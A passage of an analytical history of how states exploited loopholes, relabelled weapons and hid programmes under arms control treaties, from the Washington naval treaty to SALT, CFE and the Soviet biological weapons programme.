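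According to a design drawing described by the Naval Historical Center, in April 1922 the navy planned a converted carrier with a normal displacement of 38,830 tons, or 33,000 tons "under a special treaty definition". The treaty's definition excluded fuel and reserve water for the boilers, so the navy could legally leave thousands of tons out of the count.

Japan exploited a gap in the treaty's limits on small carriers. The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one did not count toward Japan's carrier quota of 81,000 tons. By Japan's own figures, its two large carriers had already used about 54,000 tons of that quota. In November 1929, Japan began building *Ryujo*, a carrier planned at about 8,000 tons, which would have added to the fleet without using any of the remaining quota.

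The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 closed the loophole while Japan was still building *Ryujo*. It redefined a carrier as any warship designed exclusively to carry and operate aircraft, "whatever its displacement". It also barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from mounting guns above 6.1 inches, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan no longer had a reason to keep the ship so small, and it added a second hangar to carry more aircraft. The extra height made *Ryujo* top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it in 1934, a year after completing it.

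The London treaty limited cruisers too, but the way it classified them created a new loophole. Heavy cruisers had guns above 6.1 inches, and light cruisers had guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan was allowed twelve heavy cruisers and had already built or started all of them. It still had tonnage left for light cruisers, so from 1931 it laid down the four ships of the Mogami class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. Its designers made the turret mountings large enough to take 8-inch guns later. Japan replaced the guns in 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had expired, and gained four heavy cruisers.

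No article prohibited this preparation. The Washington treaty barred its parties from preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships, beyond strengthening their decks for 6-inch guns, and from changing the calibre of the main guns on most existing battleships. Neither rule covered a light cruiser designed to become a heavy one. The United States and Britain responded by building large light cruisers of their own, the Brooklyn and Town classes, so Japan gained less from the extra guns than it had hoped.

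### Part of an orbit

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments promised "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The Soviet Union was then testing a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), a missile that would send a warhead into low orbit and fire a braking rocket to bring it down on its target before it had circled the Earth once.

An ordinary long-range missile rises to more than a thousand kilometres, where radar can detect it from far away. The Soviet warhead would stay at roughly 150 kilometres, below the horizon of American radars for most of its flight. It could also approach from the south, and the main American warning radars faced north.

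Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, revealed the system on 3 November 1967, 24 days after the treaty came into force. He said it did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests had not carried nuclear weapons. His point about the tests was sound, since the treaty did not ban testing an unarmed delivery vehicle. His argument about the orbit was weaker, because an object moving at orbital height and speed is in orbit by the usual physical definition, even if someone brings it down early. If the braking rocket had failed, the warhead would have kept circling. The Soviet government itself had announced many of the tests as launches of Kosmos satellites.

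Washington had practical reasons to accept the generous reading. McNamara considered the system less accurate than an ordinary missile, with a smaller payload, and the United States had already rejected a similar design. It was also building over-the-horizon radars that would restore some of the lost warning time. Accusing the Soviet Union of a violation would have endangered a new treaty and the arms talks the administration wanted, over a weapon that officials did not greatly fear. The Soviet Union later deployed only 18 launchers. The episode is poor evidence that the system was legal, because the United States might have read the same text more strictly if the weapon had worried it more.

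### Launchers, warheads and the SS-19

The gap in SALT I was larger, and both governments saw it before they signed the agreement in 1972. The United States had deployed its first missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1970. Each missile could strike several targets, but the agreement counted only its launcher.

The two sides had discussed banning MIRVs. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but it also required on-site inspection, which Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing. The United States had already tested its system and the Soviet Union had not, so each proposal favoured the government that made it. Henry Kissinger, who led American policy on the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

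The effect is clearest in land-based missiles. In these figures, several warheads count as one if they could be aimed only at a single target.

| Country and date | Land-based launchers | Warheads on them |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1970 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| United States, 1975 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | 1,618, including some under construction | about 1,600 |
| Soviet Union, 1984 | 1,398 | about 6,400 |

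On land, the American increase came from 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. The increase was greater at sea, where the United States replaced single-target Polaris missiles in 496 submarine launch tubes with Poseidon missiles carrying about ten warheads each. This added about 4,500 warheads without adding a tube. Over the 1970s, the American strategic arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads to more than 9,000, and the Soviet arsenal from about 2,000 to about 6,000, according to rounded Western estimates that include bombers.

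SALT I allowed both sides to continue their MIRV programmes, so these numbers aren't evidence that either side cheated. The United States gained first, but Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads each. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most US land-based missiles.

The dispute over the SS-19 missile also began with something left out of SALT I. The agreement barred the parties from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but did not define either word. The American negotiators had wanted a definition and the Soviets had refused. On 26 May 1972, the day of signing, the Americans said in a statement of their own that they would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11.

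From the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union replaced many SS-11s with SS-19s. By common American estimates, the new missile was about 50% larger and could carry at least three times the payload, including six warheads. It was heavy by the American definition, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition, and one party cannot add to an agreement by making a statement.

The two sides had agreed not to increase the existing dimensions of their silos by more than 10–15%. Even within that limit, a silo made 15% wider and 15% deeper would have 52% more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52), and engineers could also fit a larger missile by leaving less empty space around it.

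Some American critics called the SS-19 a violation. The Carter administration told the Senate in 1978 that it was not one, because the parties had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Nixon administration bears some of the blame, since it had presented the unilateral statement to Congress as a safeguard.

### How later treaties closed the gaps

After the First World War, diplomats replaced the narrow gas ban with a broad one, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It prohibits the use in war of poisonous and other gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The ban applies whether or not a projectile carries the gas, and whether or not spreading gas is the weapon's sole object, so neither German argument would work against it. But the protocol left other gaps, because states could still make and store gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the ban would no longer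 bind them if an enemy broke it (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*).

Experts working for the League of Nations came up with a more general solution, the "general purpose criterion", which bans every agent unless it serves a permitted purpose. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, dates the first full version to a draft treaty at the disarmament conference of 1932–1934. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both use the criterion.

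Naval negotiators preferred to add more limits. Another London treaty, signed in 1936, barred new battleships of less than 17,500 tons until 1943, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. This was meant to stop navies from building a new type of ship between cruisers and battleships in size. Japan's ships caused the most concern, but the rule did not bind Japan because it had left the talks.

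SALT II, signed in 1979, banned fractional orbital missiles by name and finally defined a heavy missile as one larger than the SS-19, the largest light missile then deployed. By building the SS-19, the Soviet Union had raised the size limit for light missiles. START later limited warheads as well as launchers. It also banned fractional orbital weapons, but it expired in 2009, and New START did not repeat the ban. In 2021 American officials said China had tested a glide vehicle that travelled around much of the globe before descending. China, which was not a party to any of these treaties, said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

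Lamberth and Scharre conclude that in wartime states have complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, partly because simple rules make restraint easier to coordinate. They acknowledge that the complicated US–Soviet treaties are an exception, and attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and setting limits that applied in peacetime. A complete ban also removes many of the boundaries that a state could exploit. But governments that want to keep some of a weapon cannot ban it outright, and a numerical limit always needs a rule about what to count.

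### Whether loophole abuse is cheating

When a state uses a real loophole, the other parties have no right to claim a material breach, so they can only amend the text, build something to counter the advantage, or leave. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) does constrain far-fetched readings by requiring states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in the light of its purpose. That rule does not help much when the parties had different purposes, as they usually do in arms control.

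Under a fair test, a state fails if it used a reading that it knew the other parties would have rejected when they signed. The cruiser race and the MIRV build-up pass easily, because everyone knew that the agreements did not cover those weapons. The SS-19 passes too, because the Soviet negotiators had openly refused the American definition. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* probably fail, even though the Americans disclosed their reading. The Mogami class probably fails too, because Japan accepted a limit on heavy cruisers and then designed ships that could exceed it as soon as the treaty lapsed. The test is unnecessary for the chlorine attack if, as seems likely, the attack broke the separate rule against poison.

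Some loophole abuse can therefore fairly be called "cheating", but governments should use the word sparingly. If a state accepts a gap in a treaty to secure the other limits, and later calls the use of that gap a violation, its rival can correctly reply that the treaty allows it, as the Soviet Union could over the SS-19.

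## Redefining limited weapons as something else

Governments have redefined limited weapons by name, purpose, owner or measurements, and by reading the treaty's text in a new way.

### Tanks called tractors

The Treaty of Versailles prohibited Germany from making "armoured cars, tanks and all similar constructions suitable for use in war". In the mid-1920s the German army ordered six prototypes of a *Grosstraktor* ("large tractor") from Daimler-Benz, Krupp and Rheinmetall. Each had tracks, a turret and a 75-millimetre gun. By 1930 the army also had a *Leichttraktor* ("light tractor") with a smaller gun. It called its first mass-produced tank, the Panzer I, an "agricultural tractor" during development. The first production vehicles, in 1934, came without turrets.

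The names gave Germany no legal argument, because a tractor with a turret and a gun is surely a construction suitable for use in war. They helped mainly with paperwork, because officers and firms could write contracts, order parts and ship prototypes to a secret test ground in the Soviet Union without using the word "tank". Anyone who saw a prototype would have recognised it as a tank, but the Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, before the firms had finished the first one.

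### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A claim about purpose is harder to dismiss, because the same machine can often do several jobs. The ABM Treaty of 1972 let each side defend only two areas against missiles, later one, and banned laying the groundwork for a nationwide defence. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically from a fixed building, would be the slowest part of such a defence to build. These radars can warn of an attack, track satellites or guide interceptors.

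The negotiators dealt with this by letting each side build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that a radar in that position can see missiles coming but cannot follow them over the country's interior or guide interceptors to them.

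But an agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars that tracked objects in space, wherever they stood. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for an American defence institute that favours strict enforcement, reports that the United States had sought a right to approve radars built for such purposes, and then advance notice of them. The Soviet Union refused both requests.

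In July 1983 American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The receiver building eventually rose to about 82 metres. Analysts estimated that work had begun in 1981 or 1982, so American intelligence had missed a project of this size for a year or more.

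The Soviet Union said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In the treaty's consultative commission, its delegates added that nobody could judge compliance until the radar began to operate. Under that argument, a state could finish a forbidden radar before anyone was entitled to object. Soviet officials also proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal, although a space-tracking radar would have been exempt wherever it was built.

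The Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking could be checked technically. Its design, location and direction were poorly suited to that work, and Soviet representatives eventually conceded this in the commission. In 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track ballistic missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network.

In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the radar site. They found the radar badly suited both to tracking satellites and to managing a missile defence, and concluded that it was for early warning. Podvig and Woolf report that the visitors thought its location and direction conflicted with the treaty. According to Koch and colleagues, they considered it too early in construction to count as a violation. The accounts are compatible if the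 visitors meant that the finished radar would violate the treaty. But the treaty's supporters had counted on spotting such radars years before they worked, and waiting for completion would have given up that advance notice.

The Soviet Union charged in turn that the United States was violating the treaty by replacing its old warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased arrays, since neither place is on the periphery of American territory. American officials replied that they were only modernising sites that predated the treaty. Podvig and Woolf write that the Soviet concern "appeared to have some technical merit", which may be too mild. The treaty's modernisation clause covered missile defence systems and their components but did not mention early-warning radars, so the United States was also presenting new radars as old ones. Its position was better than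 the Soviet one because warning radars had stood at both sites when the parties signed the treaty, and because it did not lie about what the new ones were for.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was clearly in the wrong place, but it was probably less dangerous than American officials claimed. In December 1985 the Reagan administration said that the radar and other activities suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory". Some Defense Department officials thought the site ideal for managing such a defence, but Podvig and Woolf consider the radar unsuitable for that role. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called it an apparently isolated case that the two sides could settle by negotiation. The administration had a motive to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating. In 1983 it had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative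 (SDI), a plan for a nationwide missile defence that would itself conflict with the treaty, and Soviet cheating helped it answer critics of the plan.

After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, Soviet leaders mostly stopped repeating the space-tracking story in private and offered trades instead. They proposed to halt construction if the United States did the same at Thule and Fylingdales. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to dismantle the equipment in return for a promise not to withdraw from the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on demolition and warned that the dispute could block the next strategic arms treaty. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation.

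Shevardnadze blamed the military and said the political leadership had taken four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues reasonably disbelieve him. The Politburo had reportedly approved the site, and in November 1987 Shevardnadze himself had signed a memorandum setting out the Soviet negotiating position on it.

Former Soviet officials have given a mundane reason for the violation. The planners' first choice was Norilsk, in the far north, where the radar would have been legal. But building on the permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive, so they moved the radar south to Krasnoyarsk. They knew this broke the treaty but expected the United States to treat it as a technicality. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what remained of the radar into a furniture factory.

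### A new missile or an old one

Negotiators can try to prevent disputes over purpose by writing a numerical test into the treaty. SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, allowed each party to test and deploy only "one new type of light ICBM" (intercontinental ballistic missile). The parties had learned from the SS-19 that an undefined term could cause problems, so they agreed that a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from the old model's by more than 5%. Throw-weight is, roughly, the weight of the warheads and other equipment that a missile can send towards its targets.

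In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, which it declared as its one permitted new type. In February 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on a truck. The Soviet Union called the SS-25 a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that the SS-25 had 50% more throw-weight than the SS-13. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's.

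His argument could have been right. Suppose the American estimates were 100 units for the SS-13 and 150 for the SS-25. A modernised SS-13 could exceed the original by up to 5%, so by these estimates the SS-25 was far over the limit. But if the true figure was 18% above the estimate for the SS-13 and 18% below it for the SS-25, the real values would be 118 and 123. The difference would be about 4%, within the limit. Two errors of that size in opposite directions were unlikely, but people outside the two governments could not rule them out.

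The Soviet Union did not publish the specifications of its missiles, so the United States had to work them out by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the performance data that a test missile radios to the ground. The Soviet Union encrypted much of this data, and American officials said it did so most heavily on the SS-25. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the officials admitted that deciding when it did was a "judgment call".

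American officials also argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing missile, as the Soviet Union claimed, and not a new one that exceeded the Soviet allowance. The treaty required the warhead of an existing single-warhead missile to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that nobody could add more warheads later. By American estimates, the SS-25's warhead was too light.

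The Soviet Union's own figures later weakened its case further. In data exchanged under START, it listed throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25, an increase of 67%. START used its own definition of throw-weight, so these figures are not an exact test of compliance with SALT II, but the change of definition seems unlikely to explain such a large excess over SALT II's 5% limit.

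The SS-25 was therefore probably a new type, but building it did not violate a treaty in force, because the United States never ratified SALT II. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, called the deployment an "unquestionable violation of Soviet assurances", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. By June 1986 he was calling each of the 72 deployed missiles a violation of the agreement itself, which overstated SALT II's legal force. Meanwhile, the United States had used its own allowance for the MX missile and was developing a second new missile, the Midgetman. US officials correctly said that this would break no rule until they tested the missile in flight.

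### Army tanks under naval command

The CFE Treaty limited tanks, artillery and other equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its 22 signatories exchanged data on their forces in November 1990, just before signing, and the Soviet figures alarmed the others. The Soviet Union had reported 41,580 tanks in the area in July 1988 but declared only 20,694. The United States at first suspected that 20,000 to 40,000 pieces of equipment of all kinds were missing from the declaration.

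The Soviet Union had moved most of the missing equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty would not apply. By its own count, it had moved about 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces. Shevardnadze had described these transfers in a letter to the Americans in October 1990, and American intelligence later reduced the unexplained remainder to 2,000–3,000 items. The move was loophole abuse rather than redefinition, because the Soviet Union did not claim that the tanks it moved were something else. According to Hansard (1991), a British minister told Parliament that the move was "not illegal under the treaty" but that it created a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the treaty's area.

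The Soviet Union redefined some of the equipment that stayed. It placed three army divisions under naval command, partly in a new coastal defence force, and said that the treaty did not cover naval units. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, told American negotiators that the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. The Soviet Union also left out vehicles belonging to its nuclear missile troops and civil defence units.

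| Soviet force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 |

The treaty counted all equipment in the listed categories unless a specific exemption applied, and none covered naval units on land. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading. More inspection would not have helped, because the Soviet Union had itself supplied the numbers in the table. In response, the United States refused to submit the treaty for ratification (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

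The two sides reached a settlement in June 1991 that let each keep its own reading of the treaty. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, the drafters invented the phrase "conventional armaments and equipment in the Treaty-limited categories" to refer to the disputed weapons without saying whether the treaty limited them. The naval units kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union promised to cut an equal amount elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Half of most of these cuts, including 467 of the tanks, had to take place west of the Urals.

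The Soviet Union won some concessions. Its missile troops kept 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits under an exemption for internal security. Inspectors could visit the naval units only through challenge inspections, which a state could refuse in some circumstances. The settlement also let the Soviet Union convert 753 troop carriers into "look-alikes" that the treaty did not count, by removing the seats from one side and welding in ammunition racks. This also relabelled weapons, but the parties had agreed to it in advance and inspectors could see the racks.

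The most useful part for the future was a general rule that land-based equipment in the limited categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the parties had agreed on a specific exception. A government could no longer take a tank out of the totals by giving it to a different service.

Some US senators complained that the Soviet Union never had to renounce its interpretation. They had a point about the precedent, but the other signatories got nearly all the reductions they were entitled to, and demanding a public retreat might have lost them the treaty, which the Soviet General Staff was already unhappy with.

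### The broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty

While the United States was pressing the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk, the Reagan administration adopted a doubtful reading of the same treaty. Article V bans each side from developing, testing or deploying missile defences that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. SDI researchers hoped to use lasers and other new weapons in space. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed each side to develop and test defences that used new physical principles.

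Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V of the treaty did not cover lasers. The treaty defined a missile defence system as one "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which Sofaer took to mean the technology of 1972. An agreed statement attached to the treaty said that the parties would discuss limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if anyone created them. Sofaer read this statement as restricting only the deployment of such systems.

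On the traditional reading, the definition covers any system that counters long-range missiles, and "currently" only introduces the parts that such systems had at the time. A laser that shoots down missiles is therefore a missile defence, and Article V bans testing it in space. The agreed statement still has a purpose on this reading, because it stops either side from deploying lasers at the fixed land sites that Article V does not cover.

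Sofaer's best argument was that the Soviet negotiators had never clearly accepted a ban on testing future technologies, and that the United States should not observe a limit that did not bind its rival. But the Nixon administration had explained the treaty to the Senate in 1972 according to the traditional reading, and before October 1985 the Reagan administration had told Congress that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new reading, though another member, Paul Nitze, supported it. The Soviet government also rejected it, which undercut the claim that the ban bound only one side.

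Outsiders could not check Sofaer's account of the negotiations at first because the record was secret. Senators demanded access, and Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and concluded in March 1987 that it did not support the broad interpretation. Later that year Congress withheld money for tests that the traditional interpretation prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional interpretation in July 1993.

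The United States never violated the treaty on this basis. Within days of McFarlane's statement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that SDI would keep to the narrow one as a matter of policy. This makes the episode less serious than Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union built a radar the treaty prohibited. But the administration was claiming a right to ignore one of the treaty's central limits whenever it chose.

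### What made a claim checkable

The Soviet claim about the Krasnoyarsk radar failed largely because the negotiators had tied a radar's purpose to its location, which satellites could photograph. If the treaty had banned only radars "for" missile defence, the Soviet Union might have kept defending the claim until the radar was switched on.

The 5% rule looked more rigorous but was harder to apply, because it required more precision than American estimates could reliably provide. START's negotiators learned from this, banning most encryption of telemetry and requiring the parties to exchange recordings of it. They also raised the threshold for extra throw-weight to 21%, and counted the increase only if the length of the missile's first stage had also changed by at least 5%, which inspectors can measure with far less help from the owner.

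Better measurement can't settle disputes over what a treaty's text means, such as those in the naval and SDI cases. The useful evidence in those cases was the wording, the negotiating record and what governments had told their own parliaments when they ratified. Keeping the negotiating record secret helps any government that wants to reinterpret the treaty, at least until others read the record.

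### The missile with the red box

States do not always dispute a doubtful label. In the 2000s, Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles and producing only one long-range land-based missile, the single-warhead Topol-M. START prohibited a party from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. It also required a new type to differ substantially from existing ones, so that a party could not evade the rule by renaming a missile.

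In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf describe the two missiles as essentially identical and say the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation. By all indications both governments knew this, but the United States chose not to raise it as a compliance issue.

Inspectors still needed a way to tell the two missiles apart, and START normally required a visible difference related to how the missiles worked. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would instead mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar, and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container. The box had no military function, but both sides had accepted it as a label and inspectors could check it.

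Podvig and Woolf argue that the RS-24 could count as militarily significant, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. By that measure it mattered more than the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the United States disputed for six years, though the comparison is a little unfair because START was due to expire in December 2009 and Russia put the first RS-24s into service in 2010. The United States had overlooked a doubtful test programme, but an objection would have delayed the extra warheads by a few years at most.

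## Hidden programmes and false declarations

A government that has no plausible argument for a forbidden weapon has to hide it. Between 1920 and 1992, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union all did so by moving the work abroad, announcing false figures or putting military research inside civilian institutes.

### German rearmament abroad

The Treaty of Versailles let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, but gave them no rights beyond its borders. Some of the treaty's bans also applied only within Germany. Article 191, for example, prohibited building or acquiring submarines "in Germany".

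In 1922 German shipyards, with the navy's backing, opened an office in The Hague to design submarines for foreign navies. It had a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw ("engineering office for shipbuilding"). According to Koch and colleagues, Spain, Finland and Turkey let Germans run sea trials of the finished submarines, which gave German sailors experience they could not legally get at home. By 1934 the navy had smuggled enough frames and parts for 12 submarines into its base at Kiel. It commissioned the first in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines.

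The German army turned to the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty and wanted German technology. According to HistoryNet, General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army, set up an office within his staff in late 1920 called Special Group R (for *Russland*, Russia). *German Military in the Soviet Union 1918-1933*, on the enthusiasts' website Feldgrau, dates the agreement that allowed German bases on Soviet soil to 11 August 1922. A front company in Berlin handled the contracts and the money.

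The Germans opened a flying school at Lipetsk in 1925. By the end of the decade they also had a tank school near Kazan, code-named Kama, and a gas test site near the Volga, code-named Tomka. German and Soviet units trained together at Tomka and held exercises with chemical weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at Lipetsk, the largest of the three sites, and every German aircraft manufacturer tested prototypes there. Officers formally left the army first and travelled as civilians.

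Seeckt had hoped that Soviet factories would produce munitions, ships, aircraft and gas for Germany, but most of these plans failed because of the Soviet Union's economic troubles. The army gained mainly trained people and tested designs, which were easier to bring home unnoticed than large stocks of weapons.

Koch and colleagues suggest that arms production abroad may not have been a technical violation, because the treaty did not explicitly prohibit it. This reading is fair for the Dutch design office, and for the plants in Sweden and the Netherlands where the arms maker Krupp developed guns and tanks. It does not apply to the artillery shells that Krupp made in Russia and shipped to Germany, since the treaty banned arms imports. It is also hard to apply to Lipetsk, because Article 179 prohibited Germany from sending any military or air mission to a foreign country.

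The Allied control commission knew a good deal about violations inside Germany, despite German obstruction. German liaison officers blocked or delayed its visits and usually warned the sites in advance. For most of 1923, Germany barred French and Belgian inspectors. In December 1924, the commission reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training volunteers outside the permitted army and held excess equipment.

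The commission knew less about Germany's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union until December 1926, when the Manchester Guardian reported on it and Philipp Scheidemann, a former German head of government, described it in parliament. Koch and colleagues write that the Allies had long known about everything in his speech except the Russian connection. The commission still left the following month. Krupp's weapons designers, who had been working under a false company name, then moved back to the firm's main complex in Essen.

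The exposure did not close the Soviet sites either. Melville (1932) devoted whole chapters to the German army's secret activities in Russia, and the book reached a second printing in London while the schools were still running. Hitler's government shut them in 1933, as relations with Moscow soured. The programme's existence was therefore public for more than half of its life, though its details remained secret.

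### False tonnage

The naval treaties required each power to tell the others the displacement of its new ships, but nobody had a right to check. The agreed measure, "standard displacement", excluded fuel. The actual weights below are rounded from post-war estimates, which can differ by several hundred tons.

| Ship or class | Begun | Treaty in force | Declared tons | Actual tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
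| Takao class cruisers, Japan | 1927 | Washington | 9,850 | about 11,400 |
| Deutschland class "pocket battleships", Germany | 1929 | Versailles | 10,000 | 10,600–12,300 |
| Zara class cruisers, Italy | 1929 | Washington | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 |
| Mogami class cruisers, Japan | 1931 | Washington and London | 8,500 | about 11,000 |
| Littorio class battleships, Italy | 1934 | Washington | 35,000 | about 40,700 |
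| *Soryu*, carrier, Japan | 1934 | Washington and London | 10,050 | about 15,900 |
| Admiral Hipper class cruisers, Germany | 1935 | Anglo-German agreement of 1935 | 10,000 | about 14,000 |
| *Bismarck*, battleship, Germany | 1936 | Anglo-German agreement of 1935 | 35,000 | about 41,700 |

Some of the excess was accidental, since Japanese designers repeatedly underestimated how much their cruisers would weigh. The declaration for the carrier *Soryu* is the hardest to excuse. By its own count, Japan had 20,100 tons of its carrier quota left and wanted two more carriers, so it declared *Soryu* at exactly half of that, 10,050 tons. The finished ship was almost 60% heavier than declared.

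Other navies noticed little of this. They could see a ship's length and guns in photographs, but they had to infer its weight from how deep it sat in the water. On a ship the size of the *Bismarck*, an extra 6,700 tons adds only about a metre of draught, and a full load of fuel adds about as much. An observer who did not know how full the tanks were could not tell an illegal ship from a legal one that had just refuelled.

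The British caught one Italian violation by luck. In August 1936 a fuel explosion damaged the *Gorizia*, a Zara-class cruiser, and the ship went into dock at Gibraltar, where British engineers reportedly worked out that it was well over the limit. The British also doubted the figures for Japan's Mogami class. According to a well-known story, the Royal Navy's chief designer said that the Japanese were either building their ships out of cardboard or lying. But before the war the Admiralty largely accepted the German figure for the *Bismarck*.

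The battleship *Yamato* is not in the table because Japan began building it after the limits had lapsed, but Japan kept it secret too. It hid the ship behind screens at the dockyard and described its 18-inch guns as 16-inch ones. The ship's standard displacement was about 64,000 tons, far more than foreign navies guessed. Japan had started designing it in 1934, while the Washington and London limits still applied, but those treaties did not restrict design work.

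### Weapons research under civilian cover

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, by far the largest hidden violation now known, was harder to detect than a warship because from outside it looked like ordinary medical and agricultural research.

The Biological Weapons Convention made hiding a weapons programme easier because the United States and the Soviet Union, when they negotiated the final text, deleted the verification and the ban on research that Britain's original draft had included. This account comes from Milton Leitenberg's slides on the history of the Soviet programme, published by the University of Maryland (2013). When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it stated that it possessed no biological weapons, but it had run an offensive programme since 1928 and had decided around 1971 to build a much bigger one.

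Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme with Leitenberg, traces that decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern genetics. He reportedly said that the party leadership would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would give full support to one new weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the most influential in winning support for the programme.

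The cover organisation, Biopreparat, dates from 1973. It presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, and had about forty research and production sites. The defence ministry ran its own institutes alongside it, and the agriculture ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock.

Estimates of the programme's size differ widely. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, put the total at about 70,000 people, including 40,000 in Biopreparat, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers (Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000 for the whole programme. Alibek's figure for Biopreparat alone exceeds that total, so differences over which other ministries to include cannot fully explain the gap. He may have counted everybody on the payroll, including people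 who did civilian work.

Biopreparat's institutes had layers of cover stories. The "open legend", told to local people and most visitors, was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of the work was civilian to make the story believable. Staff who needed to know more heard the "closed legend", that the institute worked on defence against germ attack. Only staff with the top clearance knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and each had two KGB departments that controlled its documents and communications.

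The Soviet public knew little about the ban. *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force but left out the two articles listing what it prohibited. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. That is possible, but Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's senior scientists, scoffed at the idea that any but the very youngest could have failed to understand what the work was for.

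### Did Soviet leaders believe the Americans were cheating?

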